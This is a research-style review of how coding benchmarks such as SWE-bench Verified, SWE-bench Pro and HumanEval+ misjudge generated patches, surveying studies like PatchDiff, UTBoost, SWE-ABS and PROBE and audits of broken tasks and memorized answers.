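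Wrong solutions that pass the tests also make small differences between leading models hard to interpret. Claude Fable 5.1 scored only 0.74 points higher than Claude Fable 5 on LiveCodeBench. If 2% of Fable 5.1's passing programs were wrong, its score would be about 1.8 points too high. The gap would still be accurate if both scores were too high by the same amount, but nobody can assume that without checking the programs.

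Better tests also can't fix a benchmark whose problems are in the training data. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, notes that popular benchmarks overlap substantially with public training data and that models score higher on the overlapping problems. Benchmarks therefore need new problems regularly. The last public set of LiveCodeBench Pro, a related contest benchmark, covers July to September 2025.

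Researchers still use the older benchmarks for experiments in which the absolute score matters less. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, ran five older OpenAI models on HumanEval+ with 27 versions of the instructions. Combining a request for a particular output format, an expert role and a statement of the task's importance lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 12.2 points more than expected from their separate effects. That is 20 problems, which is also how many of GPT-4's programs passed the original tests but failed HumanEval+.

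Some collections of short problems are also still hard. *Vibe Coding* puts the best scores on BigCodeBench, whose tasks require calls to many software libraries, at around 60%. BigCodeBench's tests run 99% of the branches in the reference solutions on average. But high coverage alone is weak evidence that few wrong programs pass, because the coverage-based HumanEval suite caught only 4 of GPT-4's 20 hidden failures.

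## How many wrong changes to real codebases pass the tests?

Researchers ran into wrong patches that pass the tests long before language models could edit a codebase. In automated program repair, a tool tries one change after another to a faulty program until it finds a version that passes the tests. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) rechecked the published patches of three such tools, GenProg, RSRepair and AE. They found that the overwhelming majority were wrong. Most didn't even pass the tests, but errors in the software that checked them had hidden this.

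The same team then built Kali, a repair tool that can only delete functionality. According to a technical report of the same title, Kali found at least as many test-passing patches as the three earlier tools. Deletion works this well because a test often fails due to a single faulty feature. If no other test depends on that feature, removing it makes the failing test pass.

Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* that researchers had been using the same tests to guide repair tools and to judge their patches, which can't separate a correct patch from one that merely fits the tests. Smith and colleagues instead used one test suite to repair student-written programs and an independent one to grade the results. On programs that already passed most of their tests, the tools broke tests about as often as they fixed them. Novice programmers also wrote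 patches that fitted only the tests they had, and the tools did no worse than these novices.

In a study from the same year, Martinez and colleagues judged only 11 of 84 test-passing patches for real Java bugs to be correct. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, cite this work but warn against applying it directly to SWE-bench. The older tools could see the tests and keep trying until a patch passed. An agent on SWE-bench works from the issue without seeing the grading tests, so it can't fit its patch to them in the same way, though a wrong patch can still pass.

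### Tests written for one fix

Developers usually write a test to check their own fix, not to catch every wrong patch that someone else might submit, and some fixes come with no test at all. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked three older or smaller models to redo 212 small changes to projects written in C, then ran the projects' tests and read every patch. For FFmpeg, a library that processes audio and video, all 56 of the GPT-4o patches they could test passed. But they judged only 10 of GPT-4o's 75 FFmpeg patches correct, so at least 46 of the 56 passing patches were wrong. In eight of the 75 cases, GPT-4o had returned the code unchanged, which is enough to pass when no test covers the bug.

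SWE-bench avoids this extreme because every task has at least one fail-to-pass test, but a single test may check only a small part of the correct behavior. The 93 developers who screened tasks for SWE-bench Verified mainly looked for vague issues and tests that would reject correct patches. They weren't asked to imagine all the wrong patches a test would accept, which is much harder to do by reading.

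### Running the rest of the project's tests

SWE-bench also skips many existing tests. It runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break a feature tested in another file and still count as a solution.

Wang and colleagues took all 877 passing patches on SWE-bench Verified from three systems, CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands, and ran every test file in each project against them. They ignored tests of coding style and tests that gave inconsistent results. Of these patches, 68 (7.8%) failed at least one test that the reference patch passed. Counting them as failures lowered the three systems' resolve rates by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points.

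One task was to make Django, a framework for building websites, store session data in an older format when a certain setting was on. CodeStory's patch wrote data that Django's existing function for reading the old format couldn't decode. A test of that function would have caught the mistake, but it wasn't run because it was in a file that the pull request hadn't changed.

This is the strongest evidence that SWE-bench scores are inflated, because it uses the developers' own tests. Nobody had to write new ones or decide what the issue meant.

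### Comparing patches with the reference

Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, a differential testing tool for patches, to look for mistakes that even the full test suite misses. PatchDiff finds functions that the patch affects and that the project's tests call directly. It gives GPT-4o-mini one of these functions with the reference patch and the agent's patch, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It then runs each test 20 times with each patch to filter out unreliable tests.

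PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). The full test suites had caught only 45 of these.

One of the 260 was CodeStory's patch for an issue in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy doesn't allow points with imaginary coordinates. A user reported that with automatic evaluation switched off, even the point (1, 2) caused the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". SymPy checks each coordinate by taking its imaginary part and raising the error if Python treats the result as true. The imaginary part of 1 is normally 0, which Python treats as false, but with evaluation off SymPy returns an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true.

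The developers' patch asks whether the imaginary part is definitely nonzero. CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off. This is what happens with evaluation off, where i is the imaginary unit:

| Point | Before the fix | Reference patch | CodeStory's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | error | accepted | accepted |
| (i, 1) | error | error | accepted |

CodeStory's patch fixes the reported problem but breaks something that used to work. It passed because the tests that SWE-bench runs don't cover the broken behavior, though PatchDiff generated a test that covers it.

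A difference in behaviour doesn't prove that a patch is wrong, so Wang and colleagues examined a sample of 77 of the 260 by hand. They found that 22 (28.6%) were certainly wrong and 4 were correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, because the patches differed on details that the issue didn't specify.

Half of the 22 wrong patches resolved the issue but damaged something else, as in the SymPy example. Six fixed only part of the problem, three made unrelated changes to the program's behaviour, and two contained plain coding errors, such as catching an error type that the program hadn't defined. Of the 77 divergent patches, 21 differed from the reference because they made an extra change, and only 4 because they left one out.

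If 28.6% of all 260 divergent patches are wrong, then about 11% of the passing patches are wrong, including the 23 that failed only the full test suites. That inflates the three resolve rates by about 6 percentage points on average (the paper gives 6.4 in the text and 6.2 in the abstract). This estimate counts all the undecided patches as correct.

### UTBoost

PatchDiff compares one patch at a time with the reference. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead aimed to add permanent tests to the benchmark, so that future submissions would be run against them too. Their tool gives GPT-4o the issue, the original tests and an outline of the codebase. The model picks the file, then the function, then the lines where a new test belongs, and writes the test. If the reference and an agent's patch get different results on the new test, two of the researchers check whether the original tests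 were at fault.

One of the gaps was in seaborn, a library for drawing charts. To resolve the issue, a patch had to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in the x or y data. The original test had missing values in both. A patch from an IBM agent removed the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists had different lengths. It passed the original test but failed when only x had a missing value, which is probably more common in real data.

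Yu and colleagues found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests. Of the 584 patches that had passed on those tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. The 15.7% covers only patches for those 26 tasks, so it can't be compared with Wang and colleagues' 11%, which covers every passing patch.

The grading software also had errors. SWE-bench reads the log of a test run to see which tests passed, and it misread entries that ran over more than one line. In one Django task, it mistook the comment "Regression for #9362" for the name of a test. Correcting the log reader exposed 79 wrong patches, nearly as many as the new tests did.

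With both corrections, the leading system, from Amazon, fell from 55.0% to 53.6%. That tied it with devlo, which had been second and fell from 54.2% to the same score.

### SWE-ABS: attacking the tests with wrong patches

UTBoost found few weak tasks, partly because it didn't target particular mistakes. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which shares some researchers with UTBoost, had the test writer target first code that the tests didn't run and then wrong patches that the tests didn't catch.

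GPT-5 first writes extra tests from the issue, the reference patch and the original tests. It then looks for checks that depend on incidental details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens them. Next, a program traces which lines in the surrounding function or class affect the changed lines or depend on them. If the tests don't run all of these lines, GPT-5 writes more tests to reach the rest.

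GPT-5 then tries to write a patch that is wrong but still passes the original tests. These patches are mutants, but the changes are much subtler than a swapped comparison sign. Language models vote three times on whether each mutant concerns the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference. GPT-5 then adds a test to reject any wrong mutant that passes the strengthened tests, and loosens any test that rejects a correct one.

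In one task, the astronomy library astropy had to read a file format that treats capital and small letters the same. The word "NO" in these files marks a missing value. The reference patch converts each word to capitals before comparing it. GPT-5's mutant accepts only "NO" and "no", the only two spellings in the original tests, so it fails on a file containing "No". Measuring test coverage would help little here, because the faulty line runs on any data value.

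Yu and colleagues applied the new tests to patches from the 30 highest-scoring systems on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. Of the 11,041 patches that had passed, the new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%), which came from 251 of the 500 tasks. The average resolve rate fell by 14.6 percentage points. The top system, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

They also measured how much each kind of test contributed:

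| Tests added | Tasks with a rejected patch | Average fall in resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's initial tests | 190 | 10.3 points |
| Plus tests for unexecuted code | 198 | 11.3 points |
| Plus tests against wrong patches | 251 | 14.6 points |

Tests for unexecuted code added only 8 tasks, while tests targeting wrong patches added 53. This matches the results on HumanEval, where a suite chosen for coverage caught few of GPT-4's hidden mistakes. But most of the effect came from asking a strong model for more tests, before either of these refinements.

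Two of the researchers classified 100 rejected patches to see what kinds of mistakes the original tests had missed. They labelled 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes. In a typical logic error, an agent was supposed to make Django's "Save as new" button depend on permission to add records instead of permission to change them. The agent required both permissions, so the button stayed hidden from users who could only add records, a case the original tests didn't cover.

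### What share of the wrong patches had passed?

The 19.8% is a share of the passing patches. The share of *wrong* patches that pass, called f in the earlier error model, is considerably higher for a strong system. The top system passed 394 of the 500 tasks under the original tests and 311 under the new ones, so if the SWE-ABS verdicts are right, 83 of its passing patches were wrong. It also failed 106 tasks outright, which makes 189 wrong patches in all. The original tests therefore accepted 44% of its wrong patches, even though only 21% of its passing patches were wrong.

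The same calculation for three models that worked with only a command line gives:

| System | Passed original tests | Passed SWE-ABS tests | Share of passing patches that were wrong | Share of wrong patches that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 394 | 311 | 21% | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 372 | 290 | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 116 | 84 | 28% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 | 28 | 30% | 3% |

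As on HumanEval, the tests accept a much larger share of a strong system's wrong answers than of a weak one's. The calculation assumes that the original tests rejected no correct patches. This isn't quite true, and f would be somewhat higher without that assumption.

Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues also tried 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark on which the best system then solved only 45.9% of tasks. The new tests rejected at least one passing patch on 97 of the 150 tasks, or 65%. This rate can't be compared directly with the 50% on SWE-bench Verified, because they drew the 150 only from tasks that at least one system had passed, whereas the 500 Verified tasks include some with no passing patch to reject.

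### Variants of the reference patch

*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar method, PROBE, which starts by looking for weaknesses in the original tests. It runs them on altered versions of the reference patch and generates new tests only where an altered version passes.

Some variants came from 32 fixed rules, such as making a condition always false, and others came from GPT-5-mini. On 385 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (77%), at least one variant passed all the original tests. The fixed rules produced such a variant on only 50 tasks, compared with 380 for GPT-5-mini, so traditional mutation testing would have made these test suites look much stronger than they are.

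The 77% is the share of tasks on which a wrong patch of this kind could pass the tests, not the share on which agents submit one. A few of the surviving variants may be equivalent to the reference despite the filtering.

For each surviving variant, GPT-5-mini tries to write a test that the reference passes and the variant fails. PROBE then rewrites the reference in ways that shouldn't affect its behaviour, such as renaming variables or turning one kind of loop into another, and discards any test that fails on a rewritten version. A language model also screens out tests tied to the reference's implementation. This left 1,014 new tests covering 211 tasks.

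One of the new tests caught an incomplete patch by TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code. The task was to change how Django's `escape()` function writes special characters. Another function, `urlize()`, has to convert those characters back before it turns web addresses into links. The developers updated both functions, but TRAE updated only `escape()`, which was all the original test checked. The new test passes text through both functions and checks the resulting link.

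The new tests lowered the resolve rates of ten leading systems by 4.2 to 9.0 points, with an average of 6.6. They rejected 329 patches. When Li and colleagues read 66 of these, they judged them all to be wrong, although they mention elsewhere in the paper that one rejection was ambiguous. (They also cite PatchDiff's 29.6% as the share of patches that are incorrect, when it is the share that behave differently from the reference.)

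They then ran UTBoost on the same ten systems, using GPT-5-mini for both tools. UTBoost rejected 129 patches, only 14 of which were among the 329 that PROBE rejected. The ten systems had about 3,850 passing patches between them, so rejecting 129 and 329 of them at random would give an overlap of about 11. Li and colleagues take the small overlap as a sign that the methods find different mistakes, but it would also be small if one of the tools often rejected correct patches.

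### Do better tests change the ranking?

All three attempts to strengthen the tests changed the order of the leaderboard. UTBoost changed 11 of 45 positions in its original study. Under SWE-ABS, all of the top 30 systems changed rank, and TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code dropped from first to fifth. Under PROBE, the two leaders stayed tied, but Atlassian's Rovo Dev fell to eighth.

Counting changed positions exaggerates the effect of added tests, because the leading systems have such similar scores. The 30 systems in the SWE-ABS study originally scored between 70.4% and 78.8%. When Yu and colleagues applied UTBoost's tests to them, the average score fell by only 0.7 points, but 24 systems changed position. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of a single agent can differ by several points, so many of these positions could have changed without any new tests.

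The ranking hardly changes when scores are further apart. The SWE-ABS study also includes 29 models that worked with only a command line. Their original scores ranged from 8.0% to 74.4%, and no model moved more than three places in the ranking.

There is better evidence that some of the corrections are real. Seven systems appear with the same original score in both the SWE-ABS and PROBE studies. On both sets of new tests, EPAM's agent and ACoder score higher than Rovo Dev, and Harness AI scores higher than an older version of TRAE. The two rankings of the seven systems differ only in the position of TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, which comes first under PROBE and third under SWE-ABS. The gaps are small, but two methods that rejected correct patches at random would be unlikely to agree this well.

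### Why the estimates differ so much

| Check on SWE-bench Verified | Systems | Passing patches rejected or judged wrong | Average fall in resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost, applied in the SWE-ABS study | 30 | 1.0% | 0.7 points |
| UTBoost, rerun by Li and colleagues | 10 | about 3% | 2.4 points |
| All developer tests | 3 | 7.8% | 4.5 points |
| PatchDiff and all developer tests, extrapolated | 3 | 11.0% | about 6 points |
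| PROBE | 10 | 8.5% | 6.6 points |
| SWE-ABS | 30 | 19.8% | 14.6 points |

The choice of systems explains some of the spread. The three systems in Wang and colleagues' study solved 53% to 62% of tasks, while those in the later studies solved 70% or more. A system with more passing patches has more that could be wrong. UTBoost's tests may also have been better at catching mistakes by the 2024 agents whose patches helped reveal the gaps in the original tests.

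But the largest difference remains among the seven systems that both studies tested. Their scores fell by an average of 7.3 points under PROBE and 14.8 under SWE-ABS, so the difference must come from the tests. PROBE added tests to 211 tasks and discarded nearly a quarter of its candidate tests because they were too closely tied to the reference solution. SWE-ABS tried to strengthen every task, used a larger model, and kept its initial broad tests as well as those aimed at particular mutants. Some of its tests were too strict, and Yu and colleagues had to correct them in 53 tasks. Without those tasks, the average fall under SWE-ABS is 11.2 points.

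The estimates also depend on what counts as wrong when the issue is vague. Wang and colleagues left 51 of their 77 sampled patches undecided. One of these was for a crash in Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. It crashed when saving certain figures with Python's standard method for storing objects, because that method couldn't store the figure's canvas. CodeStory's patch dropped the canvas on saving and left it empty on loading, which is a common solution. The developers' patch kept the canvas available after loading, but the issue doesn't specify whether it should be.

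Wang and colleagues' method would give an inflation of about 6 points if all 51 undecided patches were correct, and about 18 if all were wrong. Most published estimates fall within or just below this range. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how to read the issues.

A test must either pass or fail a patch, even when researchers would be unsure whether the patch is correct. SWE-ABS rejected 25 patches for a Django task that involved changing how a database password is passed to another program. The reference patch converts the password to text first, and the 25 patches don't, so they fail if someone has entered the password as a number. Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords. A maintainer might well want the conversion, but a programmer working only from the issue could reasonably have left it out.

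## When do tests reject correct programs?

A test wrongly rejects a program when it requires something that the specification leaves open or never mentions. Benchmarks built from real codebases are prone to this because developers wrote the tests to check their own fixes. OpenAI calls such tests "narrow" if they depend on how the developers wrote the fix, such as by requiring a particular function name, and "wide" if they check behaviour that the task description doesn't ask for.

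### A function name that appears only in the tests

The SWE-bench Verified task pylint-4551 concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. A user complained that it ignored type hints, which are optional notes on what kind of value a variable should hold. The user wanted the diagram to show "a : String" if the code marked the variable `a` as text.

The developers' patch did this with a new function, `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention that name, but the test file imports the function. If a patch solves the problem without defining a function of that name, Python stops with an import error before running any tests in that file, and the task counts as unresolved even if the diagrams are correct.

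Other narrow tests require one particular value where several would be correct. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives the example of a Django date selector that crashed when someone submitted a very large year. According to the issue, a fix only has to stop the crash, but the test also requires the function to return exactly "0-0-0". A patch that returns the submitted values, as the selector already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

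### One issue described, three tested

The task sympy-18199 concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function that looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user pointed out that it misses x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. With a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17, both 0⁵ and a leave a remainder of 0, so 0 is a root, but the function doesn't return it. When p is prime, one extra check fixes this.

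The developers' pull request also fixed two other issues and made the function work when p is not prime. The benchmark's task description came from only one of the three issues, but its tests covered all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI has since renamed wide tests "underspecified prompts", which attributes the problem to the description. The benchmark's makers could repair the task either by removing the extra tests or by telling the model about the other two issues.

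### Right answers in the wrong format

Tests can also reject correct short programs over trivial differences in output. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by the speed of their code, first checks that each program gives the right output. Its researchers reviewed the rejected programs and made 21 fixes to the software that compares outputs and extracts code from a model's reply. The benchmark no longer rejects a program over formatting, letter case, the order of independent lines or the last digit of a decimal. A program that does several jobs in parallel may print its results in any order, and adding the same decimals in a different order can change the last digit.

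### How many SWE-bench Verified tasks are affected?

OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they found. The reviewers judged 82 of the tasks (59.4%) to have material flaws. Of these, 49 had narrow tests, 26 had wide tests and 7 had other problems.

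The 59% applies only to the audited tasks. OpenAI chose them because o3 often failed them, and a model will fail a task whose tests reject correct solutions, so the rate can't be extended to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the full 500. That figure is a minimum, because the audit left out the other 362 tasks, whose tests accept what o3 usually writes but might still reject a less common correct solution.

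Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier estimated a lower error rate of 5–10% for the whole benchmark. It based this on results such as a review of 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, in which its staff judged 14 invalid. OpenAI may have found more flaws because it had many more people look at each task.

Aggarwal and Hu gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the description and tests for each of the 500 tasks and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged the 117 tasks (23%) for which both models answered no. On separate tasks with known answers, this method flagged 89% of those whose tests human reviewers had found too strict and 4% of those known to be fine. These were clear cases, though, so the error rate on borderline tasks is unknown.

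The 30 best systems resolved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. Over-strict tests would produce this gap, but the two models might instead have flagged the harder tasks. To find out, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests of the new behaviour. With the looser tests, 61% passed.

Loosening any test lets more patches through, so Aggarwal and Hu also made Claude loosen tests on tasks that neither model had flagged. Of the patches that had failed on those tasks, 29% then passed, most of them on five tasks. On four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them. Some of the 61% are probably wrong in the same way. If all of the 61% were correct, each of the 30 systems would have solved another 33 to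 60 tasks, which is best read as an upper limit.

*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) assumes in its main analysis that SWE-bench Verified never rejects a patch that maintainers would accept. That assumption would be risky even if the correction were much smaller.

### Passing with a remembered answer

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, has tests that use a new setting called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django did add it in version 4.1. The model's training data evidently included Django's later release notes, and the model used the name from them.

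To see how common such memorization was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task in SWE-bench Verified, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the reference patch or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

A model that can recite a patch may not have relied on it. Aggarwal and Hu point out that an agent can also guess an unstated detail or infer it from the surrounding code. But the reasoning on django-14725 is fairly direct evidence of recall.

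A patch that passes because the model remembered a name may still be correct, so "resolved" can be the right verdict. But the tests are unfair to models that write equally good patches with a different name. In the earlier error model, r is the chance that the tests reject a correct program. It is close to 0 for a model that remembers the name and close to 1 for one that would have to guess it. A benchmark with many such tasks gives higher scores to models that have seen the answers, even if they are no better at programming.

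### The replacement had the same problem

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. SWE-bench Pro tasks include extra notes on requirements and interfaces, which give many of the names the tests depend on.

A day later, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, made with the help of Claude. One task came from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. Its developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and had written tests that matched the mistake. One test checks whether 3 "is not one of" [5, 3.14159, 4]. The correct answer is true, but the test requires false. The developers later fixed the bug, but the benchmark kept the old tests, which reject any program that follows the requirements.

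OpenAI audited the benchmark and published the results in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and two separate reviews then examined those 286. In one, AI agents ran the tests and studied the codebase, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

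The engineers and the agents sometimes disagreed about what was wrong with a task. They differed most over tests that were too weak, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the accuracy of the total depends on how many broken tasks the filter missed.

### How can a model score 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken?

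By the time of the audit, the best score on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If nobody could pass a broken task, that score would be impossible:

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Highest possible score if no broken task could be passed | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Broken tasks passed by a model scoring 80.3% | at least 56 | at least 105 |
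| The same, leaving out tasks whose main fault is weak tests | at least 26 | at least 36 |

The last two rows assume that the model solved every sound task. It probably didn't, so the real numbers are likely to be higher.

Weak tests explain part of the discrepancy, because they make a task easier to pass. The other faults don't always make a task impossible. A test that requires a particular name rejects only patches that use a different one, and some names are easy to guess from the style of the codebase. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged four tasks in SWE-bench Verified that nearly every leading system passes. The tests for these tasks require, for example, an exact error message or a fixed list order, and the systems usually make the same choice as the developers.

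Memorization could also explain some of the passes, although OpenAI found much less of it in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified. None of the models it tested could reproduce a complete reference patch from SWE-bench Pro.

A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 tasks, which is fewer than the number either review judged broken. If its score rises to 85%, the gain could come from better programming or from guessing more of the hidden requirements, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

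### Datacurve's error rates

Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, measured how often the tests in SWE-bench Pro wrongly accept or reject a patch. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, published in May 2026, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark. Ten model configurations attempted each task three times, and a language model judged whether the patches solved the problem. The SWE-bench Pro tests accepted 8.5% of wrong patches and rejected 24% of correct ones, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. Datacurve's site gives the SWE-bench Pro rates as 8% and 25%.

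If tests pass 8.5% of incorrect programs (f = 0.085) and reject 24% of correct ones (r = 0.24), a model that was right 80% of the time would score 62.5%. A model that was right 26% of the time would also score 26%, because the wrongly passed programs would offset the wrongly rejected ones. A score can therefore be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

These rates can't hold for every model on the whole benchmark. If they did, even a model that always wrote correct patches would score only 76%, but a model had reached 80.3% by July. The sample of 30 tasks may have been unusually bad, or later models may be better at matching what the tests expect. Datacurve also has an interest in the comparison with DeepSWE, and the language model it used as a judge could have made mistakes. Still, OpenAI's audit also found that false rejection is a serious problem in SWE-bench Pro.

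### Do false rejections change the ranking?

*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) uses the term "specification-oracle gap" for tests that depend on information missing from the description. Ding built a tool that looks for names, file paths and exact values that the tests use but the description doesn't state, and applied it to SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded milestones. In 25 of them, at least one test depended on a name or path that an agent could not infer.

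These gaps appear to cause many failures. Across 35 published runs, the parts of the software with such a test failed 80.6% of the time, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Some of that difference could be because the affected parts are harder, but Ding also tested the mechanism directly. Withholding a single hidden name from the reference solution stopped the tests from compiling in 126 of 128 cases.

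Yet removing the affected tests hardly changed the agents' ranking. A task that every agent fails lowers all their scores equally, so it can't change their order. The gaps mattered more within individual codebases, where they favoured agents that reproduced the original project's names.

Aggarwal and Hu found that rankings shifted more on SWE-bench Verified. If every patch that passed the loosened tests counted as a success, 28 of the top 30 systems would change rank, by up to 10 positions. But as with the added tests, the close scores at the top exaggerate the effect.

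False rejections can do more damage when they affect one side of a comparison more than the other. *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?* (2026) compared the repairs GPT-5.5 made to digital circuit designs from an error report alone with those it made when it also had the specification. The tests simulated each repaired circuit for 200 clock cycles and compared it with the reference at every cycle. With the error report alone, 60 of 79 repairs passed, but only 51 did when the specification was added, which suggests that the specification made the model worse.

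Skipping the comparison at the first cycle raised the results to 72 without the specification and 78 with it, so the specification now seemed to help. The original tests had rejected 39 repairs that formal proofs showed were equivalent to the reference, 27 of them from the runs with the specification. The experiment made only one attempt per circuit in each condition, so it is weak evidence of how much specifications help in general. But the proofs leave little doubt that the tests were wrong, and their errors were enough to reverse the result.

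### The trade-off between the two errors

A program must pass every test in a suite, so adding a test can make a passing program fail but never the reverse. An added test therefore can't increase the number of incorrect programs accepted or reduce the number of correct programs rejected. If each of 40 tests had an independent 1% chance of rejecting a correct program, the suite would reject 33% of correct programs.

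Tests can reject correct programs when they are too strict. For example, Yu and colleagues had to correct over-strict SWE-ABS tests for 53 SWE-bench Verified tasks, or 10.6% of the benchmark. They call this figure a false-negative rate, but it is the share of tasks with a faulty test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject.

Whether stricter tests improve an evaluation depends partly on the model. Suppose a suite accepts 20% of wrong programs and rejects no correct ones. Adding tests reduces false acceptances to 10% of wrong programs but rejects 5% of correct ones. For a model that is right 20% of the time, the share of programs with a wrong verdict falls from 16% to 9%. For a model that is right 80% of the time, it rises from 4% to 6%, because most of its programs are correct and can be falsely rejected. In practice, a strong model's mistakes are also harder to catch, so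 there are more false acceptances for extra tests to remove. But as models improve, false rejections from over-strict tests make up a larger share of the total error.

A loosened test may accept incorrect programs. For one pylint task, Claude loosened a test for Aggarwal and Hu, and the new version accepts any absolute file path that contains the word "pylint". Correct patches pass, but so would a patch that puts the file in `/tmp/pylint`, which the issue gives no reason to do.

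Many suites contain some tests that are too strict and others that are too loose. In a SWE-bench Pro task from the forum software NodeBB, new users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address. According to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, both tests supply an email address, so a patch that still requires one can pass.

Benchmark makers can also keep the test and add the missing detail to the task description. This makes the verdict fairer but gives the model part of the solution. According to the same post, the requirements in SWE-bench Pro often go well beyond what the tests check and describe details of the reference patch. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) found that revealing more names of functions and other parts of the reference solution did not consistently raise the number of tasks models solved.

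Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish the hidden requirements its tests assume, along with a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Hidden requirements are easier to avoid when building the benchmark. Ding checked four more benchmarks and found unstated details in a third or more of the tasks whose descriptions were release notes or summaries by a language model. There were almost none where people had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests.

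## What does a good test suite cost, and how does the cost vary between software tasks?

Experts have taken from about half an hour to more than 40 hours to build a programming task by hand, including its tests. The time depends on how carefully they check the tests and on the kind of software, because some programs are much harder to test than others.

### Where the time goes

For *ClassEval*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2023) built 100 tasks that each ask for a Python class, a group of functions that share data. One person wrote the description of each class, another checked it, and a third joined in if they disagreed. The same people then wrote at least five tests for each function, plus others that call several functions in sequence. Four other programmers wrote the reference solutions and ran the tests on them.

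The whole project took about 500 hours, or five hours per task. Each class has an average of 33.1 tests, so this comes to about nine minutes per test, including time spent on the description and the solution. The team stopped at 100 tasks because the work was laborious.

The figure would have been higher if they hadn't chosen tasks that are easy to test. They left out network programs, graphical interfaces, charts, system software and programs that do several things at once, partly because simple checks can't easily verify them. They also avoided functions such as one that closes a database connection.

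Even so, *ClassEval* needed repairs. *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes* (2026) reports incomplete descriptions and tests that didn't match the functions they tested. Some tasks depended on files, random numbers or the current time, so the same program could pass on one run and fail on the next.

Tests also need a stable environment, with fixed versions of the right libraries and tools. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) lists unreliable environments as one of three main problems with the original SWE-bench, because they could make tests fail regardless of the model's code. Anyone who runs the benchmark may have to repeat some of the setup work. Epoch AI uses only 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, which it has validated on its own infrastructure. For *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, four researchers reviewed 200 tasks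 by hand. The paper's comparison of eight models still covers only 179 of them, because the others produced an evaluation error for at least one model.

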